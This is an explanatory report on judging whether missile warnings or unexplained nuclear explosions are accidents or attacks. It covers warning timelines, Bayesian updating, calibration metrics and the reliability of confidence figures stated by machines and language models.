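# Accident or attack? Using machine-stated probabilities to attribute high-stakes events under time pressure

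## The decision, its deadline and the possible explanations

Attribution means judging what caused an event, who was behind it and whether anyone intended it. Air crash investigators may take a year to do this. When a warning system reports a nuclear attack, or a nuclear weapon explodes and nobody knows why, leaders have minutes or days, and a machine may produce a conclusion before they do. Some systems attach a number or a level of confidence to the conclusion, which is the machine's stated probability. This problem has existed since automatic missile warning began, and officers rejected false warnings of attack in 1960 and 1983.

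*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes a fictional case set in 2028. A US Space Force sergeant in Colorado is watching a missile-warning console when it reports an incoming missile. He used to check such warnings against the sensor's settings and raw data, but new machine-learning software now interprets the data for him, and he can no longer see it. He is trained to evaluate and report a warning in less than two minutes. If the screen also read "attack, 95 percent", a detail not in the paper, he would have to judge whether to trust that number as well as whether the missile was real.

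In his case, nothing has landed yet. If the missiles exist, they are in flight, and the deadline is their arrival. A different problem arises when an explosion of unknown cause has already happened in a city or at a military base. Dunlop and Smith (2006), in *Who Did It?*, expect that within hours there would be little doubt that such an explosion was nuclear. It would still be unclear whose weapon it was and whether anyone meant it to go off.

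A war could bring both problems at once. US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, requires its staff to assess every nuclear detonation separately, whatever they concluded about earlier ones. The rule comes from a 2011 instruction that Hayes (2026) examines in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*.

### The competing explanations

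Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, distinguish three routes to nuclear war between the United States and Russia. In a deliberate first attack, a state attacks with accurate information about its situation. In an accidental or unauthorized launch or detonation, safeguards fail and a weapon is launched or explodes without direction from leaders. In an inadvertent attack, a state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. The three differ in what people in the launching state knew and ordered, which radar cannot measure, so the same radar track could come from any of them.

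That scheme puts accidents and unauthorized use under one heading. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) distinguishes them. People who know they lack the authority, such as a rogue military unit or thieves, carry out an unauthorized detonation, while nobody authorizes an accident. The difference matters in the first hours because a rogue unit may well hold more weapons. The paper also treats separately a bomb built by a non-state group, which acts deliberately but perhaps with no state behind it.

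| Explanation | What has happened | Behind a warning? | Behind a nuclear explosion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | The leaders of a state or armed group order an attack, knowing that they are starting it | Yes | Yes |
| Inadvertent attack | A state "retaliates" for an attack that never took place | Yes | Yes |
| Unauthorized use | People without the authority to order it launch or detonate a weapon on purpose | Yes | Yes |
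| Accidental detonation | A weapon explodes though nobody ordered or intended it | Only if sensors or staff take the explosion for part of an attack | Yes |
| Sensor, software or operator error | The warning system reports an attack with no outside event behind it | Yes | No |
| Harmless event misread | A real but innocent event resembles an attack | Yes | No |
| Deception by a third party | An outsider fakes a warning, or stages a real explosion so that one state blames another | Yes | Yes |

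Errors inside the warning system can be human or technical. In 1979 a technician loaded a training tape with a simulated attack into a working computer at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian warning organization. In 1980 a faulty computer chip set off alerts. Misread events are real events outside the system that are mistaken for a possible attack. Baum and colleagues cite a NATO exercise that alarmed the Soviet Union in 1983 and a Norwegian research rocket that Russian warning staff took for a possible missile in 1995. An officer who suspects an error can check the equipment, but one who suspects a misread event needs to know who is launching what that day.

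Deception is harder to classify, because the deceiver chooses what the evidence looks like. Falcone and colleagues describe two forms of "spoofing", the injection of false data into a warning system. They argue that a rival nuclear power would more probably use it to hide real missiles, and a terrorist group or a weaker state to fake nonexistent ones. A real bomb can also be used to deceive. Dunlop and Smith suggest that terrorists who struck Moscow might hope Russia would retaliate against the United States. Conversely, Chichester (2024), in *Nuclear Forensics*, lists the possibility that a state attacks in secret and tries to blame a non-state group.

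Ordinary false alarms are probably a much more common source of trouble than nuclear terrorism. In the model of Barrett and colleagues, the median rate of mistaken indications serious enough to reach a national leader is about 0.01 a year from ordinary false alarms and 0.0006 a year from nuclear terrorism. The terrorism figure rests on an expert survey and on ranges that Barrett and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. It also depends on the assumption that terrorists do not time an attack to coincide with a crisis, which a deceiver would want to do.

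### How the minutes and the days run out

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, divides that half hour as follows.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A US infrared satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must report their initial confidence in the threat: no, medium or high |
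| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 22 | The president gives an order and proves his or her identity; the order goes out and launch crews check it |
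| 22 to 27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The warning teams thus have three minutes to report after the satellite's detection, and the sergeant in the 2028 story gets fewer than two of them. The president has seven minutes to deliberate, or between eight and thirteen counting from the first call. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two to three minutes at best. The two estimates may be closer than they look, because radar confirmation arrives between minute 10 and minute 15, and a president who waits for it before weighing a response has between two and seven minutes left.

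Missiles launched from a submarine close to the coast leave less time for all of this. Working from 1986 estimates by Wallace and two co-authors, Barrett and colleagues put the most likely decision time at effectively zero for Russia. For the United States, they put it at a little over three minutes if leaders act on one kind of sensor and effectively zero if they wait for two kinds.

The cut-off at minute 17 exists because the United States keeps the option of firing its land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them, a disputed policy called launch under attack. A president may always decline to launch and continue gathering information, as Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) point out in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required.

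After an unexplained explosion, evidence arrives over a period of seconds to weeks. Seismic waves reach monitoring stations within seconds to about ten minutes, according to Chichester, and instruments pick up the other immediate signals within a few days. Dunlop and Smith expect an estimate of the explosive yield within hours. Laboratories would need several weeks to analyze the debris for the type of nuclear material, its history and the sophistication of the design, and some isotopes would take days to measure with certainty.

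During the era of US nuclear testing, full results took months, according to the National Research Council's *Nuclear Forensics* (2010), even though the scientists were studying their own country's bombs. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) reports that the timeline for supporting attribution has improved since 2010, despite organizational setbacks.

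Leaders would feel a deadline here even though no incoming warhead sets one. Chambers and colleagues think that after an enemy's nuclear strike in a regional war, the pressure to respond could build within hours or a few days, with no definite cut-off. *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics* in The National Interest warns that analysis lasting weeks would take far longer than the public and other governments expect to wait for an answer. Dunlop and Smith see some benefit in the delay, since leaders can honestly tell their citizens that action must wait for the evidence. That argument is weaker if a second bomb may be on its way.

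### False alarms and missed attacks

A warning system can fail in two ways. It can raise a false alarm, which can lead a state to start a nuclear war by retaliating against an attack that never happened. The other failure is a missed attack, a real attack that nobody recognizes in time, so leaders may fail to take action that would have protected the country.

Reducing one error increases the other because real and false signals overlap. When an infrared satellite registers a bright spot, it may be a missile's exhaust or the glare of the sun, and some exhaust plumes look faint from orbit while some glare is strong. Someone has to choose how strong a signal must be before the system reports a launch. A low threshold catches nearly every missile but also lets in a good deal of sunlight, and raising it removes the sunlight but also some of the missiles. In the instruction that Hayes examined,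 Strategic Command acknowledges that its staff can adjust the relation between detection and mistaken reports, but that the potential for mistaken reports "can never be eliminated".

How much evidence to require depends on the harm each kind of error would do. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in a region, Strategic Command accepts more false reports to get faster warnings, since the main effect of a false report is that soldiers take shelter unnecessarily. For attacks on North America, it requires "unambiguous" warning. Hayes doubts that this is realistic, because information in a real crisis is normally degraded.

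More evidence can reduce both errors, but it takes time to collect. Barrett and colleagues compare leaders who act on one kind of sensor, satellite or radar, with leaders who wait for both. For a land-based missile attack on the United States, the most likely decision time is about 20 minutes with one kind and about 15 with both, so waiting for confirmation leaves roughly five minutes less to decide. Both figures are longer than Blair's because they rest on different assumptions. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries wait for confirmation in calm periods and act on one kind of sensor in a crisis. They also cite an account of NORAD's practice in which staff in a crisis would count the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action as a sign of attack, so a breakdown could be mistaken for evidence of one.

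Researchers disagree about how often the trade goes wrong. Chambers and colleagues consider a massive US launch against no threat at all extremely unlikely, because staff have identified every past false warning before the president had to make a decision. They worry more about misjudgement during a real conflict. Barrett and colleagues, however, count one false warning that did reach a national leader, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when Russia's leadership explicitly considered a nuclear response.

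### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

Three terms from probability theory describe how a warning should change a person's mind. The prior probability of an explanation is how likely it was before the evidence arrived, and the posterior probability is how likely it is after taking the evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another.

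A car alarm goes off at night, and the owner wonders whether a thief or a passing lorry set it off. Suppose thieves try the car on one night in 10,000, and the alarm sounds on 95 percent of those nights and on 1 percent of the others. The likelihood ratio is 95, so the alarm is strong evidence of a thief. But over 10,000 nights the owner will hear about 100 alarms set off by lorries, cats and wind, and about one set off by a thief, so the posterior probability of a thief is roughly 1 percent.

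If the car is parked instead on a street where thieves try it on one night in 100, the alarm and the likelihood ratio stay the same, but the posterior rises to about one half.

Missile warning in peacetime resembles the quiet street. According to the yearly counts that Barrett and colleagues use, US officers held 999 conferences from 1977 to 1983 to evaluate a possible missile threat. Six led to a conference at the next level, none is known to have reached the level that involves the president, and no attack came. NORAD stopped releasing such counts in the mid-1980s. In a crisis, however, intelligence reports raise the estimated chance of an attack before any sensor has reacted, so Barrett and colleagues liken them to a prior.

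The sergeant's "95 percent" could be a posterior probability or the share of real launches that the software recognizes. If it is a posterior, somebody gave the software a prior, and he needs to know what circumstances that prior assumed. He also needs to know whether the figure is calibrated, so that about 95 in 100 such warnings turn out to be real. If it is the share of real launches recognized, it is only one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio, and he cannot tell how worried to be until he knows how often the same message appears when nobody has launched anything.

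## What a machine's stated probability means

The sergeant's "95 percent" could have been a posterior probability or the share of real launches that his software recognizes. It is also common for such a number to be a raw score, a value between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability but that nobody has checked against results. Another common source is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which can generate a sentence giving a confidence level for its own answer. An officer could see any of these four as "attack, 99 percent".

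### Four readings of one number

Rocket attacks on a base in a war zone are a convenient example because they can happen often enough to be counted. Suppose the base's software examines 10,000 radar signals a month, of which 100 come from incoming rockets and the rest from birds, aircraft and weather. For one of these signals, the screen shows "rocket, 99 percent". The table uses imaginary figures.

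| What the 99 percent is | What else the officer needs to know | Chance of a rocket |
|---|---|---|
| A raw score | Of past signals with this score, 60 in 100 were rockets | 60 percent |
| The probability of the message if there is a rocket | The message also appears for 2 percent of harmless signals | 33 percent |
| The probability of a rocket given the signal | The software's built-in prior matches the base's 1 in 100 | 99 percent |
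| A language model's report about its own answer | When this model wrote "99 percent" in the past, it was right 80 times in 100 | 80 percent |

The 33 percent comes from counting a month's messages. The message appears for 99 of the 100 rockets and 198 of the 9,900 harmless signals, so one message in three is about a real rocket. A posterior probability doesn't require this counting, but its built-in prior has to match the proportion of rockets among the signals at the base. If the developers trained the software on equal numbers of rockets and harmless signals and never corrected for it, adjusting the prior with Bayes' rule, the formula for combining a prior with evidence, lowers the 99 percent to 50.

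An officer would probably sound the shelter alarm in all of these cases, since sheltering does little harm if the alarm is false. Firing back at the supposed launch site is much harder to justify at a probability of 33 percent than at 99 percent.

A language model usually writes out its reasoning, then an answer, then the probability that the answer is correct, as described in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). The probability is generated text like the rest. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that it may partly reflect the wording of the request or the model's habit of following instructions.

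Developers with access to a model's internals can instead look at the probabilities it computes for each possible next word. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes overconfidence as pervasive when developers use such raw scores directly as confidence. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), cites a study in which models trained on human feedback could state confidence figures that were more reliable than their internal probabilities. Neither kind of number is safe to use until someone has checked it against actual outcomes.

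### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p, the event happens in a share p of the cases where the forecaster states p, or P(event | stated probability = p) = p. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an overconfident program that predicts rain with 90 percent probability when only 70 percent of such days turn out wet. Calibration describes a whole record of forecasts, so nobody can tell from one forecast whether its source is calibrated.

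The following table holds ten imaginary forecasts.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of rain | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Did it rain? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the forecasts into groups with similar stated probabilities and finds the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened. The ECE is the average of these gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

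ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_b − y_b|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in group b, N is the total number, p_b is the group's average stated probability and y_b is the share that came true. In the table, it rained on three of the five "90 percent" days, a gap of 0.30, and on one of the five "20 percent" days, a gap of zero. The ECE is therefore 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

Ten forecasts are far too few to judge calibration. If it had also rained on day 4, the ECE would have fallen to 0.05. ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that the result also depends on the number of groups chosen. Because the ECE is an average, it can hide a large error in the range that matters most. The forecaster in the table is off by 30 percentage points when it states 90 percent, the level at which a warning officer would be most inclined to act.

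Given enough past results, developers can often repair poor calibration. Nizri and colleagues trained a neural network on about ten years of daily weather records from Australia and then applied isotonic regression, a method that replaces raw scores with the frequencies observed in past data while keeping their order. The ECE fell from 0.089 to 0.008. Accuracy hardly moved, from 79.5 to 79.7 percent, because the method changes the numbers attached to the forecasts and adds no new information about the weather. (Whether people then make better use of the numbers is a separate question.)

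A perfectly calibrated forecaster can be useless. It rained on four of the ten days in the table, so a forecaster who said "40 percent" every morning would have an ECE of zero but would never help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* makes the same point about language models. A model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has no calibration error, but its stated confidence can't be used to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Similarly, a missile-warning screen that showed the same tiny probability of attack every minute for decades could be well calibrated without helping anyone recognize an attack.

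A useful warning system also has to discriminate, which means giving higher numbers to real events than to false ones. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real event received a higher number than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The ten forecasts in the table score about 0.71, and the forecaster who always says 40 percent scores 0.5.

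### Events too rare to check

Both measures need a record of outcomes, and there is hardly any for nuclear attack. To see how long the record would have to be, suppose a system has raised n alarms and every one was right. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out a value of p when that chance falls below 5 percent, which for large n happens when p is above about 3/n.

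A record of 300 alarms without a mistake thus rules out error rates above roughly 1 percent. Supporting a figure like the 99.9 percent that a US warning computer gave in 1960 would take about 3,000 alarms without a mistake, or about 4,700 with one. The calculation assumes that the alarms are independent and that the equipment and conditions stay the same, so a major software update would cast doubt on the whole count.

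The six higher-level conferences held from 1977 to 1983, called threat assessment conferences, are a tiny sample by comparison. At that rate, collecting 3,000 alarms would take 3,500 years. All six were false alarms, so they can't be used to estimate what share of real attacks the system would recognize.

But engineers can test the narrower claim that somebody has launched a missile. According to Hayes, a quiet shift at the Colorado base that runs the US warning satellites typically involves six to 20 missiles. At that rate, 3,000 launches would take 150 to 500 shifts.

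Two incidents show that "launch" and "attack" are separate claims. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon registered a space object as a submarine-launched missile, and officers convened a threat assessment conference, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. They convened another in March 1980 over real missiles. Odom (1980), in the White House memorandum *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported launches from the Kuril Islands near Japan and called them "not unusual", except that the projected path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

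A long record of ordinary launches would help engineers estimate how often a radar makes the 1979 mistake. It would have helped much less in 1980, when the sensors correctly detected a launch and the question was what the launch meant.

Simulated launches can substitute for missing data, and a computer can generate 3,000 of them quickly, but a system that makes no errors on them could still make errors on real launches. Falcone and colleagues point out that realistic simulations depend on intelligence about an adversary's missiles, which may be wrong, and that there may be too few real events to reveal the error. They also warn that software trained too heavily on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one.

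A classifier's stated probability may not fall when it is given an unfamiliar object. Many classifiers divide 100 percent among the categories they learned in training, with no category for "something else". They therefore have to classify the object as something familiar, and may do so with a probability of 99 percent.

Falcone and colleagues note that, because attacks are so rare, such software will be correct each time it reports "no attack", and operators may come to overrate it. For example, a program that could never report a nuclear attack on the United States would have a perfect record so far.

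### How well language models know when they are right

Researchers can measure calibration on types of question for which many answers are known, and several groups did so for language models in 2026. The results vary widely by model and question type.

The largest gap between stated probability and actual success comes from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50 percent chance of solving, and to state a probability for each. The model then spent about three weeks trying to solve them. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or had faulty wording, 87 remained. The model's average stated probability was 62 percent, and it solved nine problems, or 10 percent.

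| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 59 percent | 42 | 52.5 percent | 4.8 percent |
| 60 to 69 percent | 19 | 62.1 percent | 5.3 percent |
| 70 to 79 percent | 17 | 72.4 percent | 17.6 percent |
| 80 to 89 percent | 8 | 82.5 percent | 37.5 percent |
| 90 to 99 percent | 1 | 90.0 percent | 0 percent |

The ECE was 0.513, so the stated probabilities were off by about 51 percentage points on average. But the AUROC was 0.714, and the share of solved problems rose with the stated probability up to the last row, which holds a single problem. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the numbers are useful for ranking problems but badly wrong as probabilities. Because the system also solved nine open problems, its results show that a very capable system can still be a poor judge of its chances.

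The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The model picked the problems because it rated them as promising, and choosing items for their high estimates tends to favour those that were overestimated. The model was also predicting its own success, whereas attribution requires judging events in the world.

Forecasting questions are closer to that task, because the model has to weigh incomplete and conflicting reports. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked eight models 287 yes-or-no questions as of July 1, 2026, and let them search only material published before that date. GPT-6 Astra had an ECE of 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.110, although their accuracy differed by less than one point on a 100-point scale. A buyer who compared only accuracy would miss this difference in calibration.

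An average gap of about six percentage points is small, but GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were only moderately informative. Their squared error was about 31 percent lower than that of answering "50 percent" to every question. On roughly a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than that constant answer, with or without the search tools. On 54 questions that also had a price on the betting site Polymarket, the leading models did about as well as the market.

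The models' weaknesses in this test matter for attribution. Searching for evidence improved forecasts overall but helped little or not at all on geopolitics. Wang and colleagues blame the volume of commentary and competing predictions about unresolved events. In cases they traced step by step, several models gave a specific but unofficial report more weight than a newer official statement, or applied a correct fact to the wrong case. The first hours after an unexplained explosion would produce many unofficial reports like these.

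*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) found a similar pattern in models' probabilities on questions about a war. The probabilities were more reliable for effects that follow a fairly clear chain of causes, such as economic ones, than for "ambiguous strategic intent". Some models also tended to answer 0.95 or 1.00, which looks impressive whenever the prediction comes true. Intent separates an attack from an accident, so high probabilities about intent deserve the least trust.

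Other studies use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent every time gives 0.25. On 4,974 questions about events, *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) reports a score of 0.095 for the best language model working alone and 0.076 for an outside forecast recalibrated on earlier results. Because the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, it does not show which of them explains the model's worse score.

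ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 somewhat older models on 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of which nobody could answer without having been at a particular place or event. The Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and honestly stated 25 percent would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person is a thin basis for comparing people with machines.

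Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, although it was newer than several models that scored better. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25 percent or between 80 and 100 percent. Because a newer model can score worse, a command center that had tested one version of a model would have to test the next version too, on questions like those it will face.

### Likelihood and confidence in words

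People in warning centers and intelligence agencies often express probabilities in words instead of numbers. Sherman Kent, an early US intelligence analyst, described the difficulty of doing this in his 1964 CIA essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, which looks back on an estimate of whether Yugoslavia would be attacked. The analysts had to decide how likely an attack was and then find words that would convey exactly that judgement to the reader.

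Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives US intelligence agencies a fixed vocabulary for expressing probability. It was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. Analysts choose one of two sets of terms.

| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1 to 5 percent |
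| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5 to 20 percent |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20 to 45 percent |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45 to 55 percent |
| Likely | Probable | 55 to 80 percent |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80 to 95 percent |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95 to 99 percent |

The scale is coarse at the ends, where precision matters most for nuclear warning. A 1 percent chance that missiles are on their way would be an emergency, yet it falls under "almost no chance", and the scale has no term for a one-in-a-million chance.

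The directive distinguishes likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from analytic confidence, which is how well the evidence and reasoning support that estimate. Confidence depends partly on the quality and quantity of the sources. An analyst may write that an attack is likely, then add that confidence in this judgement is low because it rests on one source. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids putting both in the same sentence.

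That rule has not ended the confusion, according to a 2019 review by the National Intelligence University (2024). Most agencies agreed on the levels high, moderate and low but not on the criteria for assigning them. All of them stressed the quality of sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for probability and letters for confidence in the sources, but it later dropped the experiment.

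The review calls it nonsensical to write that one imaginary country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then express low confidence in that judgement. Near-certainty about a surprising event does seem to require strong evidence. But software can easily produce a high probability that deserves low confidence, for instance when it gives a score of 0.99 to a missile unlike any in its training data. A separate confidence figure would then be valuable, if somebody can tell when the input is unfamiliar.

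Missile warning teams have their own scale, reporting "no, medium or high" confidence in the first minutes. Blair attaches no percentages to these words. In his timeline they describe confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile threat, which sounds like a likelihood. But *Defensive Watch* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985) describes radar operators who passed on the machine's data on the object, its launch time and its predicted impact, along with their own confidence in the report's validity. That is closer to a judgement about the evidence. An intelligence analyst and a warning officer on the same call could therefore mean different things by "high confidence".

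Readers also attach different numbers to the same word. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which "possible" stood for anything from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42 percent. In one experiment it cites, people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when it described a common event than a rare one. If this holds in a command center, an officer who hears that an attack is "likely" may imagine a lower number than a commuter who hears that rain is "likely".

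*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines average readings of probability terms from several earlier studies. People put "very likely" at about 85 percent and "probable" at 68, both within the official ranges, but they put "almost certain" at 92, below the official minimum of 95. Readers who have not memorized the table therefore tend to take "almost certain", the strongest term, as a little weaker than the analyst intended.

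Language models add another step at which the meaning can shift. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares the numbers that 19 models assigned to 11 probability expressions with those from 20 studies of people. Most models were consistent when they converted words to numbers and back, but a few did no better than chance. If one of those few summarized a warning for a briefing, "medium confidence" could reach the president as a percentage that no sensor or officer had given.

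## Combining the machine's number with other evidence

An officer who has just seen an alarm has to combine it with the prior probability of attack and with whatever other sensors show. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic, and it is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 20 percent is the same as odds of 0.25, or one to four. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

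posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a probability, one divides them by one plus the odds.

### One alarm in a quiet year and in a crisis

A hypothetical warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises one serious false alarm a year, in a country whose chance of being attacked is 0.1 percent a year. Of these illustrative figures, only the false alarm rate has much historical evidence behind it. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, counts six false alarms at NORAD from 1978 to 1980. The six threat assessment conferences from 1977 to 1983 come to nearly one a year.

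On any day, the chance of an alarm is 99 percent if an attack is under way and one in 365 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.99 × 365, or about 361, which makes the alarm strong evidence. But the prior probability of an attack on that day is about one in 365,000. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of about 0.001, so the chance of an attack after an alarm is about 0.1 percent. Counting gives the same answer, since in a thousand years there would be about a thousand false alarms and one real one.

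Suppose the same alarm sounds on a day of crisis, when the chance of attack is 1 percent. Only the prior has changed, as it did for the car on the riskier street. The prior odds are now 1 to 99, and multiplying by 361 gives odds of about 3.65 to 1, or a probability of about 78 percent.

The 78 percent figure depends on the false alarm rate staying the same in a crisis. That is doubtful if officers stop waiting for a second kind of sensor to confirm an alarm, because unconfirmed alarms are far more common than confirmed ones. If serious false alarms became ten times as common, the likelihood ratio would drop to 36 and the posterior to 27 percent.

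Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in their *Appendix and Supplement*, quote Blair's account of how NORAD combined evidence. Infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence had equal weight, and positive indications from any two justified high confidence. In a tense period, intelligence would already be positive, so a false alarm from one sensor would be enough for high confidence. Bayes' rule also gives weight to tension, but the amount depends on how likely an attack is. With a prior of 1 percent for the day, the alarm in the example implies a 78 percent probability of attack, and with a prior of 0.1 percent it implies 27 percent. NORAD's rule would produce "high confidence" in both cases.

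### Removing a built-in prior

Suppose the alarm sounds in the quiet year, and a program that analyzes the signal gives a 95 percent probability of attack. Its developers trained it on equal numbers of simulated attacks and false alarms, so its built-in prior odds are 1 to 1. A probability of 95 percent is odds of 19 to 1, so its likelihood ratio must be 19. The officer's own prior, after the alarm, is 0.1 percent, or odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying those odds by 19 gives 19 to 999, or a probability of attack of about 1.9 percent.

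Astronomers have the same problem when they search for quasars, the very bright centers of distant galaxies, among far more numerous stars. *Finding rare objects and building pure samples* (2008) explains that developers usually train on roughly equal classes because this helps the program to learn the boundary between them. The paper's correction is to divide each output by the old prior and multiply it by the new one. For the warning program, the calculation is:

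- attack: 0.95 ÷ 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0019
- no attack: 0.05 ÷ 0.5 × 0.999 = 0.0999

The results no longer add up to one, so the last step is to divide 0.0019 by their sum, which again gives 1.9 percent.

The officer can't do any of this without knowing the built-in prior. If the developers had already set it to 0.1 percent, a report of 95 percent would imply a likelihood ratio of about 19,000, and correcting for the prior again would discard nearly all of that evidence. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes that developers can avoid the problem by having the system output the likelihood ratio itself, which users then combine with a prior suited to current conditions.

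*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out that ordinary recalibration methods such as isotonic regression, which corrected the Australian rain forecasts, can improve a program's probabilities but do not adapt them to a changed prior. A program that is very well calibrated in peacetime would therefore understate the danger in a crisis.

Changing the prior also does not change the likelihood ratio. If real attacks look different from the simulated ones, the ratio of 19 is wrong, and the officer cannot correct it by arithmetic.

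### A second sensor

Suppose a radar also reports missiles. It confirms practically every real attack and one in 100 of the satellite's false alarms, so its likelihood ratio is 100. If its errors are independent of the satellite's, its report raises the chance of attack in the quiet year from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent.

Independence here means that whatever caused the satellite's false alarm does not make a radar error more likely. The officer may then multiply the likelihood ratios. Combining the radar's 100 with the program's 19 would give 1,900 and raise the chance of attack to about 66 percent. This is valid only if the program used no radar data, because otherwise the officer would be counting the radar twice.

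Engineers have to guard against double counting in real warning systems too. According to the Strategic Command instruction that Hayes examined, sensor messages travel over a fast path and a slower backup path, and a computer removes the duplicates. The instruction also treats one missile reported under two track numbers as an error that staff must cancel at once.

A common-cause failure is harder to notice. Suppose that 20 percent of the satellite's false alarms come from a fault in equipment that also handles the radar's data, and that this fault makes the radar confirm the alarm. The radar then confirms the 20 percent of false alarms due to the fault plus one in 100 of the rest, or 20.8 percent in total. Its likelihood ratio falls from 100 to 4.8, and the chance of attack is only about 0.5 percent.

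| Evidence | Added likelihood ratio | Chance of attack, quiet year | Chance of attack, crisis day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm alone | none | 0.1% | 78% |
| Alarm and the program's "95 percent" | 19 | 1.9% | 99% |
| Alarm and an independent radar | 100 | 9% | 99.7% |
| Alarm and a radar with the shared fault | 4.8 | 0.5% | 95% |

On the crisis day, the chance that there is no attack is about 5 percent with the shared fault and 0.3 percent without it. Although both radar figures are high, this is a large difference to someone deciding whether to fire nuclear weapons.

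Adding more sensors would not solve the problem if the fault affects them all. However many confirm the alarm, the likelihood ratio cannot rise above 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that unanimous evidence can even reduce confidence. Suppose ten extra sensors each detect 90 percent of real attacks. All ten would detect the same attack only about 35 percent of the time, whereas the fault sets off all ten in 20 percent of false alarms. Confirmation from all ten would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, compared with 4.3 for confirmation from one sensor if it were the only one. If a few sensors stayed silent, that would be evidence that the others were working normally.

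### Two physically different kinds of sensor

The United States tries to limit shared errors by requiring two physically different kinds of sensor to detect an attack, a practice known as dual phenomenology. Sunlight can mislead an infrared satellite but doesn't produce a radar echo. Space debris can produce an echo but has no hot exhaust for the satellite to detect.

A second satellite is a weaker check because both satellites rely on infrared light, so an unusual source of heat could mislead both. Strategic Command wants two satellites to view the same exhaust because their different angles help to locate and identify a missile. Requiring operators to press the release button twice can prevent them from sending a warning by accident, but it adds no evidence. The site commander may drop that rule in a crisis.

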